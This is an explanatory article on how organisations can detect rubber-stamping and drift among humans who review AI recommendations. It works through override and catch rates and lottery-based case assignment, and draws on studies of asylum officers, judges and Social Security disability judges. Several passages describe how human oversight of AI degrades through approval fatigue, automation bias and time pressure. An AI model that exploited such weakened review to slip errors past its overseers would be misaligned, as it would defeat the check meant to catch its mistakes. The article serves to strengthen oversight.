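# Detecting rubber-stamping and drift among the humans who review AI escalations

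## What counts as rubber-stamping or drift when a person reviews an AI's work?

Many organisations let an AI system handle routine cases alone and have it pass doubtful or risky ones to a person. Insurers do this with claims, public agencies with benefit appeals, and software companies with the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Each case passed on is an escalation, and it usually arrives with a recommendation that the person deciding the case, the reviewer, may accept or reject. Laws and company policies treat the reviewer as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, but an organisation can't tell from a long log of approvals whether the safeguard works. Reviewers may be approving whatever arrives, which is rubber-stamping. Their standards may also shift over months or years, which is drift.

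A hypothetical insurer employs 40 reviewers, who each decide 2,500 escalated claims a year. The AI's recommendation is wrong in 2% of those claims.

### The path of an escalated case

Suppose a homeowner files a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The insurer's AI reads the claim form, the policy and the attached documents. It pays small, clear claims by itself, but this one is above its limit, so it sends the file to a reviewer with a short summary and a recommendation to pay. The reviewer sees the summary first and can open the documents behind it. She can accept the recommendation, reject it or ask the homeowner for more information. The system then stores the recommendation, her decision, her name, the time and perhaps a reason, but nothing about what she understood. Because the AI handles the easy claims without review, its 2% error rate describes only escalated claims and may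 be quite different from its error rate on other claims.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the person gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. A log normally captures only the end of that sequence.

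The reviewer's position in the process also varies. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a mandatory sign-off a "gate", since nothing happens without it, and the power to stop a process that otherwise runs by itself a "switch". The insurer's reviewer is a gate, so every claim gets a click, but Baum and Laux do not count a person who must click "approve" each time and does so without judgment as an overseer.

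Claims review already works roughly this way in WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Private contractors, whom the government invited to use AI, decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the pilot covers six states and more than a dozen procedures. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal but not every approval, so the rule guards only against wrongful refusals. Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians' reviews make a difference. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that contractors approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, which means more than half of the initial refusals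 were reversed. Some of those reversals may reflect paperwork that arrived late, so they are not a count of AI errors.

In Nevada, officials called referees decide appeals over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes software that reads the hearing transcript, compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and gives the referee a recommended decision to verify. Gizmodo reported that state officials expected the time for writing a decision to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases. An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that the human check could add 10 to 30 minutes.

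British asylum caseworkers get an AI summary with no recommendation. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. In the pilot, it saved about 23 minutes per case. Specialists checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tool, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026 and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries it produced between April and July. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a minister told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence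 before they decide. But the decision on file may be the same whether or not the caseworker read the transcript.

With AI agents, the reviewer is often the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command, which the user then allows or refuses. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so part of the gap would exist even if users reviewed every command carefully.

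The design of the screen affects both the decision and the record of it. The Home Office also has a tool called IPIC, which suggests the next immigration case or action for an official to take up. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* found that officials must give an explanation when they reject a suggestion but not when they accept one. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK information regulator, the Home Office says that staff are free to reject suggestions, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that the tool does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application. Both accounts can be true, but accepting a suggestion still takes less work than rejecting it and leaves no explanation for an auditor to read.

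### A counterfactual test

An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have approved the recommendation even if the file had shown it was wrong. Suppose the policy in the kitchen floor example excludes slow leaks. The pipe burst overnight, so the AI correctly recommends paying, and two reviewers approve. If the file had instead included a plumber's report that the pipe had dripped for months, the same recommendation would have been wrong. One of the reviewers would have read the report and refused the claim, but the other would have approved it without opening the report. That second reviewer's approval of the real claim is a rubber stamp, even though it was correct.

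Relatedly, Baum and Laux argue that a person who watches a system and deliberately leaves it alone is still overseeing it. She doesn't change the output, but she would have stopped it if it were defective.

A correct decision is therefore poor evidence of review. A reviewer at the insurer who approved all 2,500 claims unread would be right 2,450 times. A wrong approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping either. If no plumber wrote a report, even the most careful reviewer could not have found the slow leak in the file, which is why the definition requires that the file show the error. The test also applies separately to each kind of error. A reviewer who checks every sum but never checks an exclusion is rubber-stamping coverage, even though she does review the arithmetic.

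Failing the test is not always misconduct. A reviewer who has learned that the AI almost never errs on hail damage may approve those claims without examining them and spend the time on water damage, which could be the best use of her day. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on areas where the AI was weak. The study was small and recorded how participants felt about the work, so it doesn't show which method catches more errors. An organisation that wants its reviewers to prioritise has to accept some unexamined approvals, and should decide where it will accept them.

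Several other situations produce the same log entry. The most common is justified agreement, where the reviewer examined the file and the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, most good reviews will end in agreement.

Lack of skill is harder to spot. A reviewer may read the plumber's report with care and not know that the policy excludes slow leaks. Another may know the policy well but not have time to apply it. Faas and colleagues gave their participants 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds each. A reviewer who lacks authority may see the error and still sign, because only a manager can overturn the AI and the manager never does.

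In these three situations the approval is no more of a check than a rubber stamp, since a wrong recommendation would also have been approved. Rubber-stamping differs because the reviewer had the means to examine the claim and did not use them. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from lack of time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, describes human control degrading into rubber-stamping under the pressure of throughput, which makes the size of the queue the cause.

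Faas and colleagues use a list from earlier work by Sterz and others of four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which exhaustion can weaken, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present, and the remedies differ. Training helps a reviewer who does not know the exclusion, but not one who has only 15 seconds and needs a shorter queue, or one whose manager ignores her. Employers may themselves weaken a reviewer's intention to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues note that some productivity targets reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes separate indicators for such problems. It would assess competence by counting how many deliberately inserted faults a reviewer finds without the machine's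 help, and time pressure by comparing the usual length of a review with the time available.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when the available evidence contradicts it. It often accompanies rubber-stamping but differs from it, because a reviewer can read the whole file and still be biased. She sees the plumber's report, assumes the AI took it into account, and pays. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists automation bias alongside anchoring, where people agree more readily with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own, and "approval fatigue", where repeated prompts wear down attention. Telling a biased reviewer to open more documents would not help, since she already opens them.

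### Four rates

The table shows a year of work by one of the insurer's reviewers. The AI was wrong on 50 of the 2,500 claims she reviewed and correct on the other 2,450. Her responses are invented.

| | AI recommendation wrong | AI recommendation correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 30 | 49 | 79 |
| Reviewer accepts it | 20 | 2,401 | 2,421 |
| Total | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

Her override rate is the share of all cases in which she rejects the recommendation: 79 of 2,500, or 3.2%. Her catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that she corrects, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Her false override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects, 49 of 2,450, or 2%. The AI error rate, 50 of 2,500, is a fact about the machine and the cases it escalates. One equation connects the four:

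override rate = (AI error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − AI error rate) × false override rate)

This reviewer's overall rejection rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0316. She rejects only one correct recommendation in fifty, but most of her rejections are mistakes because correct recommendations are far more common than wrong ones.

In the table, a claim is either paid or refused, so rejecting a wrong recommendation corrects it. If she also set the amount, she could reject a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong one, which would not count as a catch.

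The insurer's log contains only the right-hand column. Someone has to establish the correct answer to each claim by other means to split the 79 rejections into 30 and 49, or to find the 20 missed errors. The override rate is therefore easy to compute, while the catch rate, which the insurer cares about, takes much more work. That work also limits what audits can detect when errors are rare.

### Three patterns of drift

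Drift is a change over time in how a reviewer, or a whole group of reviewers, would decide the same cases. A change in decisions alone doesn't show drift, because the cases may have changed instead.

Sometimes one reviewer's performance diverges from her colleagues'. Suppose the reviewer in the table tires of the work and her catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, while the other 39 reviewers do not change. She now rejects 15 wrong recommendations instead of 30, and her override rate falls from 3.2% to 2.6%. Her colleagues provide a baseline if they receive similar claims.

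All 40 reviewers may also drift together. They share a manager, a set of targets and an AI system, and a change in any of these can shift the whole group. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight depends on, and this would affect everyone who uses the same tool. Comparing the reviewers with one another would not reveal a shared shift, because nobody would stand out. A group can also drift away from the machine's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 finding by Stevenson that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of software that scores how risky a defendant is, and later drifted back.

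In the remaining pattern, the cases or the AI change while the reviewers stay the same. This looks like drift in the log, though strictly speaking it isn't. Suppose the insurer installs a better model and the AI error rate halves to 1%. The reviewer from the table, whose habits haven't changed, now catches 15 of 25 wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects about 50 of 2,475 correct ones. Her override rate falls to 2.6%, the same as that of the tired reviewer, who caught only half as large a share of the errors. A storm season or a new type of policy could also change the rate.

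A reviewer's behavior can also change quickly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with people no longer reading as prompts pile up. However, each tester faced only one such command, so the figures compare different people at different stages, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

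### Judges and officials as a comparison

Few organisations have published audits of the people who review their AI systems, but researchers have long been able to study a very similar problem in courts and public agencies. These institutions employ many people to decide broadly similar cases, keep records for years, and often assign cases by lottery or rotation. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to assign cases in rotation, so far as practicable, to administrative law judges, who hear disputes over matters such as disability benefits. When cases are assigned at random or nearly so, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a large gap between two judges' approval rates. The insurer could use the same method by assigning claims to its 40 reviewers at random.

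The comparison is weaker for deference, because most of the judges and officials in that research had no machine recommendation to defer to. Even a judge who receives a risk score must still work out a sentence or parole decision, because the score is only one input, as Baum and Laux point out. The claims reviewer starts with a finished answer and can complete the case by agreeing with it. If two judges have different approval rates on similar cases, they have applied different standards. Different override rates between two claims reviewers may have the same cause, or one reviewer may have stopped reading the files.

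## What can be learned by comparing reviewers who receive similar cases?

The insurer can make its reviewers' caseloads comparable by having a computer assign every escalated claim at random among all of them. One reviewer may still get a slightly larger share of difficult claims by chance, but such differences shrink as claims accumulate. After a year, the insurer calculates each reviewer's override rate and checks whether the 40 rates differ by more than chance would produce. Any excess variation must come from the reviewers or from something associated with them, such as their manager or shift, because their caseloads don't differ systematically.

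Comparing reviewers in this way is a population-level audit, which looks at rates across many cases without establishing the right answer in each one. It takes little work because nobody has to re-examine a claim. It can show that two reviewers work differently, but not which of them is right.

### How far apart luck alone would put the reviewers

Suppose all 40 reviewers worked identically and would each reject 3.2% of recommendations in the long run. In a year of 2,500 claims, each would reject about 80, but the actual counts would scatter around that number. The standard deviation, which measures the scatter, is

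√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the shared override rate and n is the number of claims per reviewer. Here it is √(0.032 × 0.968 / 2,500) = 0.0035, or 0.35 percentage points. About 95% of identical reviewers would land within two standard deviations of the average, between 2.5% and 3.9%. That leaves about two of the 40 outside the range by luck alone, so a manager who investigates the lowest rate every year will always find someone to investigate. A single month has only about 208 claims per reviewer. The standard deviation is then 1.2 points, and a monthly rate of 1% or 5% is unremarkable.

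The insurer can also test all 40 rates together. For each reviewer, it divides the rate's distance from the average by the standard deviation and squares the result, then adds up the 40 squares. If the rates differ only by chance, the total should be around 39 and will exceed 55 only about one time in 20.

The insurer should compare reviewers within the same office, period and type of claim, because different offices may see different claims, and an update to the AI in July would change the error rate for everyone who works in the autumn. Suppose a reviewer decided 1,500 hail claims, where her colleagues reject 2% of the AI's recommendations, and 1,000 water claims, where they reject 5%. At her colleagues' rates, she would have rejected 30 + 50 = 80 recommendations, but she rejected 50. The standard deviation of such a total is about 9, so hers is more than three standard deviations below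 the expected 80.

A random-effects model assumes that reviewers' long-run override rates are spread around an average, and it estimates the width of that spread after accounting for luck. In the simplest version, the insurer subtracts the variance (the squared standard deviation) that luck would produce from the variance it observes. If the 40 yearly rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the observed variance is 0.64. Subtracting the 0.12 expected from luck leaves 0.52, so the real differences have a standard deviation of about 0.72 points.

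The model then pulls each reviewer's rate towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimated rate = average + weight × (observed rate − average)

The weight is the real variance divided by the sum of the real and chance variances. With a full year of claims it is about 0.81, so a reviewer with an observed rate of 1% gets an estimate of 1.4%. With one month of claims the weight is only 0.26, and the estimate for the same observed rate is 2.6%. Shrinkage protects reviewers from accusations based on a short run of claims, but it also makes a reviewer who has stopped rejecting anything look fairly normal until more claims accumulate.

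### Asylum officers and immigration judges

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this design to asylum decisions in the United States. It covers 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who interview applicants at eight regional offices, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. The judges hear cases that officers do not approve and cases of people who first ask for asylum when they face deportation. Clerks assigned cases to officers at random within each office, and the courts assigned cases to judges without regard to the merits of each case.

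Applicants from different countries have claims of different strength and tend to settle in different cities. The authors therefore compared colleagues within one office or court, first overall and then for applicants of one nationality. They used only countries that had at least 500 claims in 2004 and where officers or judges nationally approved at least 30% of claims. They counted an officer or judge as an outlier if that person's approval rate was more than 50% above or below the local average. If the average was 30%, for example, an outlier's rate was below 15% or above 45%.

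The main comparison covers the 527 officers who had each decided at least 50 such cases, 126,504 in all. The share of outliers ranged from 2% in one office to 51% in another. The measure exaggerates this contrast. The first office approved 62% of applicants, so an officer there could approve anywhere from 31% to 93% without counting as an outlier. The second approved 26%, so the range there was only 13% to 39%. But the share of outliers also differed widely between two offices with similar approval rates. It was 6% in the office that approved 35% of applicants and 35% in the one that approved 38%.

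One office approved 15% of Chinese applicants on average, but individual officers' approval rates ranged from 0% to 68%. Of the 52 officers, 31 were outliers. This comparison included every officer with at least 25 cases, and an officer with average standards and only 25 cases would have about a one in four chance of counting as an outlier by luck. But luck cannot explain the officer who decided 273 Chinese cases and approved none, since an average officer would have approved about 41.

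The differences between judges were just as large. The table covers judges who had each decided at least 50 cases from the country in question.

| Court | Applicants from | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Court average | Judges who were outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Albania | 5% | 96% | 67% | 14% |
| San Francisco | India | 3% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| Los Angeles | China | 9% | 81% | 36% | 45% |
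| Miami | Colombia | 5% | 88% | 30% | 50% |

If all the Miami judges had applied the same standard, a judge with 50 Colombian cases would usually have approved between 17% and 43% of them. In New York, the judges with the lowest and highest approval rates worked in the same suite of offices. Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence that judges apply different standards. Judges in Atlanta approved 7% of Chinese applicants and judges in Orlando approved 76%, but where applicants live determines their court, so the two groups may have had different claims.

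Looking at one nationality at a time also revealed disagreements that did not show in the overall rates. In one asylum office, only one officer in eleven was an outlier across all countries, yet the officers' approval rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 88%. A claims reviewer could likewise have an ordinary override rate overall yet never reject a recommendation about coverage.

The differences between asylum officers persisted even though a supervisor reviewed every decision before the office released it. Having managers sign off reviewers' work may therefore not produce a common standard. Supervisors' review also means that an officer's approval rate partly reflects the supervisor.

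In a later book, *Lives in the Balance*, Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors analysed 383,000 cases handled by asylum officers over fourteen years. According to Temple Law School's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study*, they looked at consistency within and between the eight offices and at influences unrelated to the merits of a claim, including whether the officer was a lawyer and how many asylum cases he or she had already decided.

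TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, examined the immigration courts again in 2016. Its report, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, compares the highest and lowest refusal rates among judges within each of 48 courts. Half of all asylum seekers were in courts where the gap was at least 56.8 percentage points. In Newark, the six judges' refusal rates ranged from 15.7% to 98.6%, but in twelve courts, mostly small ones, the gap was under 10 points.

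In 16 courts that TRAC had studied before, the gap was on average 27% larger in 2011–2016 than in 2008–2010. The method may explain some of that increase, because the gap depends on only two judges per court and tends to widen as more judges are compared. The later period was also twice as long, so it mixed judges who had served in different years. A random-effects estimate would be less sensitive to a single extreme judge.

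### Federal sentencing before and after the guidelines

Researchers can also measure disagreement by giving many judges the same file. In a 1970s experiment, 50 federal judges proposed sentences for identical cases, and their proposals for one case ranged from 3 to 20 years in prison. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, doubted that judges take such exercises as seriously as real cases, so they used randomly assigned cases instead. They wanted to know whether the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987 and confined judges to narrow ranges, had made judges' sentences more alike.

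Their sample contained 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. Prison sentences vary so much from case to case that judges' averages would differ widely by chance alone. To estimate the effect of chance, they assigned each judge a random draw of sentences from the whole office, which removed any real differences between judges. They measured the spread of the averages with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all the averages are equal. In 1986–87, the judges' actual averages had a coefficient of 0.154, but the random draws still produced 0.122.

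A random-effects model gave an estimate of 0.085 for the real disparity. (This is more than 0.154 minus 0.122 because the variances from luck and real differences add up, as in the insurer's calculation.) Two typical judges in the same office therefore differed by about 17% in average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93 the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. It fell less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer. The fall was about three times its margin of statistical error. It also appeared in a comparison that included only judges who served in both periods and adjusted for the changing mix of offences.

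The guidelines may not have caused all of the improvement. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell outside the guidelines. The study also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served, and parole officials had partly evened out time served under the old system.

Before the guidelines, judges tended to stay severe or lenient from one two-year period to the next, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 (1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation). The insurer could run a similar check by comparing each reviewer's override rates in odd and even months. A strong correlation would indicate lasting differences between reviewers, because differences due to chance would be unlikely to appear in both sets of months.

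The guidelines reduced disparity by limiting what judges could decide. An insurer could eliminate disparity by ordering its reviewers to accept every recommendation, so similar override rates are not evidence that the reviewers are examining the claims.

### When the assignment is not really random

The immigration courts assigned new cases through a mostly automatic process, but administrators moved some by hand to even out the workload. Returning cases usually went to the judge who had heard them before, and a judge with a heavy backlog might receive no new cases. Some courts sent cases of unaccompanied children to a particular judge. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues left out judges who mainly heard detained applicants, because those applicants have more trouble finding lawyers and evidence.

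Specialisation would cause similar problems at the insurer. If managers send suspected slow leaks to the reviewer who knows most about plumbing, and the AI is often wrong about slow leaks, she will reject more recommendations than her colleagues even if she is no more careful. Letting reviewers choose from a shared queue is worse, since a hurried reviewer can pick the claims that look simple. Strict rotation can work as well as a lottery if nobody can time a claim to reach a particular reviewer.

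An auditor can check whether cases were assigned at random by comparing reviewers' cases on traits that were fixed before assignment, such as the type of claim, the amount and the AI's recommendation. For example, the share of water claims among each reviewer's cases should differ from the average only by chance. The number of documents in the file at the time of the decision would not work, because a careful reviewer may have asked for more.

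Anderson and colleagues checked whether judges in the same office received similar proportions of drug, violent, fraud and other cases in each six-month period. For every office and period, they calculated a p-value, the probability that a fair lottery would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. These values should average about 0.5 if the lottery is fair. The researchers dropped the 23 offices whose average was below 0.405, which left 26. They also interviewed court clerks, some of whom drew judges' names from a deck of cards. All four of the otherwise suitable offices that reportedly did not assign cases at random were among the 23 dropped. But this kind of check finds only imbalances in recorded traits, so it would miss a clerk who read the files and sent the weakest drug cases to one judge while giving each judge the same number of drug cases.

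Deliberate steering of cases is a more serious problem. Ecuador's rules require courts to assign cases among their judges by lottery. In *Detection of Irregular Assignments of Cases to Judges*, del Villar Ortiz Mena (2022) used two methods to examine more than two million assignments in the country's 331 district courts between 2016 and 2020.

One method compares the share of cases each judge received with the share the rules prescribe. Suppose four judges should each receive 25% of the cases, but one receives 31% and the others 23% each. At least 6% of the cases must have gone to the wrong judge. In general, the minimum is half the sum of the gaps, here (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 2. The true figure may be higher, because two improper assignments can cancel out. Luck also makes the shares uneven in a small sample, so an auditor has to allow for that before blaming anyone.

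The other method uses how much paperwork the plaintiff or prosecutor submitted when filing the case. A lottery should give every judge the same mix of thick and thin files. This method doesn't require the auditor to know what share of cases each judge should receive, and on its own it pointed to a criminal court in Guayaquil where more than 15% of assignments were irregular.

Across the country, at least 2.6% of assignments, or about 58,000, were irregular, and 111 of the 1,568 judges were involved. A few weeks after the data ended, the judge who received the most irregular assignments faced charges over the sale of sentence reductions. Clerical errors also count as irregular, so an irregular assignment is not necessarily corrupt. The estimate depends on assumptions about which judges were eligible for each case, because the official rules did not fully describe the lottery.

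A rate of 2.6% can do harm because the insurer's AI is wrong in only 2% of escalated claims. If someone steered just those claims to a few favoured reviewers, override rates would change drastically while the number of claims per reviewer hardly moved.

### Whether a disparity is always a defect

Some legal scholars responded to the asylum findings by accepting that the disparities were real but doubting that agencies should try to remove them. In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, Legomsky considered whether consistency could be achieved without unacceptable drawbacks. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2008) reports that he feared politicians would respond by firing the outliers, which would further weaken the independence of people who decide such cases. He concluded that unequal justice is sometimes better than the alternatives.

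Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, found the evidence of disparity convincing but considered the explanations preliminary. For example, female judges had approved 53.8% of applicants and male judges 37.3%, but the two groups also had different career backgrounds, and the study had not properly separated the effects of gender and career. Taylor also drew on Legomsky's point that asylum law leaves unusually wide room for judgment. A judge has to turn a continuous scale of danger into a yes or a no, often based on one person's account, and nobody may ever learn whether the answer was right. Closer supervision can make decisions more uniform, but it also reduces judges' independence. Taylor traces this conflict through the Social Security Administration's earlier attempts to restrain judges with high approval rates.

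Ramji-Nogales and colleagues opposed quotas too. They cautioned that a judge with an unusually high approval rate might be deciding fairly while many harsher colleagues pulled the average down. They thought an unusual rate justified a closer look at a judge's work, but not punishment.

These objections don't all apply equally to the insurer. Its policy either excludes slow leaks or it doesn't, so when reviewers differ widely on coverage, some of them are probably making mistakes. They have more room for honest disagreement about what a ruined floor is worth. The objection to quotas applies in full, because a reviewer who must raise her override rate to the average can reject a few extra recommendations without reading the files.

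### Using the design on override rates

Random assignment gives every reviewer about the same AI error rate. The equation that connects the four rates then becomes, for any two of the insurer's reviewers:

difference in override rates = 0.02 × difference in catch rates + 0.98 × difference in false override rates

The override rates of a reviewer who catches every error and one who catches none would differ by only 2 percentage points if their false override rates were the same. A larger gap means at least one of them is rejecting correct recommendations. Smaller gaps are hard to interpret. When the tired reviewer's catch rate halved, her override rate fell by only 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance variation over a year. The comparison is therefore much better at finding reviewers who reject too many recommendations than at finding those who have stopped checking them.

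The comparison works only if the insurer records how each claim reached its reviewer. The log should show which reviewers were eligible at the time, which one the computer drew, and any later transfer with the reason for it. Analysts should first group claims by the reviewer originally drawn, even if someone else decided them. Otherwise, a reviewer who passes her difficult claims to a colleague changes both caseloads, and the lottery no longer guarantees that they are alike. The log should also store the claim traits needed to check the lottery, the AI's recommendation, and the version of the model that made it.

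The insurer's comparison also has to include claims that never reach an ordinary decision. Anderson and colleagues counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero because the courts had randomly assigned all the cases, not just those that ended in conviction. In the immigration court data, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues excluded 129,328 of 269,756 outcomes because the applicants had abandoned or withdrawn their cases or the cases had ended in some other way. If applicants who drew a harsh judge were more likely to give up, the remaining caseloads were no longer fully comparable. The insurer would have the same problem if it excluded claims that homeowners withdrew after a reviewer asked for more evidence.

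Finally, each decision needs a stable code for the person who made it. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also studied 126,000 decisions by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the immigration judges' rulings, but could not compare its members because the Department of Justice kept no statistics on their individual decisions. The code doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. The asylum officers appeared in the data only as numbers and their offices as letters, which was enough to find the officer with 273 refusals.

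## Does an extreme approval rate show that someone is rubber-stamping?

A reviewer's approval rate can be too extreme to be due to chance and still not show whether the reviewer reads the files. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which employs more than a thousand administrative law judges to decide appeals over disability benefits, has faced this problem in public. In 2014 members of Congress accused many of the judges of rubber-stamping, mainly because of their approval rates. In 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2025, government auditors examined the judges with extreme rates.

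A claimant reaches one of these judges after the agency has refused the claim, usually twice. The judge looks at the evidence afresh, normally after a hearing at which no lawyer represents the agency. A claimant who loses can appeal to the Appeals Council, a review body inside the agency, and then to a federal court, but nobody appeals an approval.

Approving a claim therefore means overturning an earlier refusal, so a judge who approves 99% of cases has an override rate of 99%. At the insurer, rubber-stamping would push the override rate towards zero. In both cases, the suspicious decision is the one that takes less work. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012), an audit by the agency's independent watchdog, cites an estimate that a full approval takes about four hours to draft and a refusal about eight.

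### The 75% line

The House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014), a report by the committee's Republican staff, focused on judges who approved more than 75% of their cases in a year. The average approval rate for all judges was 65.8%. Between 2005 and 2013, the judges above 75% awarded benefits to more than 1.3 million people. A committee press release, *Oversight Report Finds Disability Programs’ Rubber-Stamping Judges Waste Billions* (2014), described approval rates above 75% as "red-flag" and put the lifetime cost of these awards at about $400 billion.

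The 75% threshold came from Jasper Bede, a regional chief judge, who had testified that an approval rate above 75% or 80% raised a red flag for him. But more than 40% of judges exceeded 75% between 2005 and 2009, according to the hearing record published by the House Oversight Committee (2014), which is too many for the threshold to identify outliers. In 2010 the average rate was 67% and the standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so the threshold was only half a standard deviation above the average.

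The 1.3 million awards also can't all be counted as mistakes. Suppose the average approval rate of 65.8% was right and a judge with ordinary cases approved 80%. About 18 of every 100 of that judge's approvals would be excessive, and the other 82 would go to people who qualified.

The staff report had better evidence against individual judges, and it came from reviews of their case files. Charles Bridges approved 95% of his cases, and an internal agency review found that the evidence could not support 60% of the decisions it sampled. Harry Taylor approved 94%, and in most of the decisions the agency examined, his findings of disability were inconsistent with the medical experts' assessments.

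### The judges' defence

Bridges, Taylor and two other judges with rates above 90% testified on the day the report came out. Bridges argued that the law requires a judge to decide each case on its own record, so comparing judges' percentages implies an unlawful quota. He attributed his high output to motivation and work ethic. James Burke said the agency often refused people who deserved benefits. He described a veteran who had lost a leg and an eye. The agency had told the veteran to lose weight so that he could keep his artificial leg on during the day.

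In his defence, Taylor said that his managers had asked him to go through lists of cases that might not need a hearing, to help the office meet its productivity goals. He had made more than 8,000 decisions since 2005, almost 6,000 of them without a hearing, and a decision made without a hearing is always a full approval. His overall approval rate of 93.8% implies about 7,500 approvals, which leaves about 1,500 among the roughly 2,000 cases he heard, or 75%. If the staff put strong cases on his lists, much of his extreme rate came from the way they assigned work.

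That explanation doesn't show that Taylor read the files. Jackie Speier, a Democratic member of the committee, calculated that four 200-page cases a day would mean reading 800 pages. Taylor answered that he did this in a timely and thorough way.

Gerald Krafsur had approved 99% of his cases. He told the committee that he had seen claimants' pain "right in front of me", the Observer-Reporter reported. He said he saw every claimant in person and that the Appeals Council had never reversed one of his approvals. The council's record is weak evidence, because claimants don't appeal decisions in their favour. Krafsur also complained that he could not question the people who wrote the reports in the file, and said his approval rate would fall if he could.

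Holding a hearing doesn't guarantee that the evidence can change the decision. Krafsur confirmed having said that every certified nursing assistant who had appeared before him had been abused, a claim he based on his experience of thousands of hearings. The agency had accused him of deciding cases by his own theories, which he denied. Any judge who applies a fixed belief to a whole group of claimants could listen to each of them and still approve every claim regardless of what the file shows.

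Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, supported reviewing individual judges but opposed condemning judges broadly. He said the four witnesses did not represent the agency's 1,500 judges, whose average approval rate had fallen to 57%, the lowest since 1979. Another Democrat, Steven Horsford, called the witnesses "cherry-picked". Cummings also rejected the idea that generous judges were bankrupting the disability fund. The agency's chief actuary had forecast in 1995 that demographic changes would cause the shortfall.

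### David Daugherty and Eric Conn

David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, went well beyond carelessness. He approved nearly 99% of his cases between 2005 and his retirement in 2011. Senator Tom Coburn, who had investigated him, described the scheme at the same hearing.

Under agency rules, the oldest case normally went to the first available judge, but Daugherty used the computer system to reassign the clients of a local lawyer, Eric Conn, to himself. He then phoned Conn's office with a list of names and said whether he needed evidence of a physical or psychological problem for each one. Conn had about 30 versions of the medical form filled in beforehand and paid doctors who cooperated. In 97 of the cases that Daugherty approved, the assessment of what the claimant could still do at work was identical. His written decisions used stock wording and always found that Conn's evidence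 outweighed everything else in the file.

Daugherty eventually stopped holding hearings. In 2011 the agency reviewed a random sample of 128 of his decisions and found only one hearing that lasted more than five minutes. Coburn's committee also found $100,000 in unexplained cash deposits in Daugherty's bank account. Both men pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2017.

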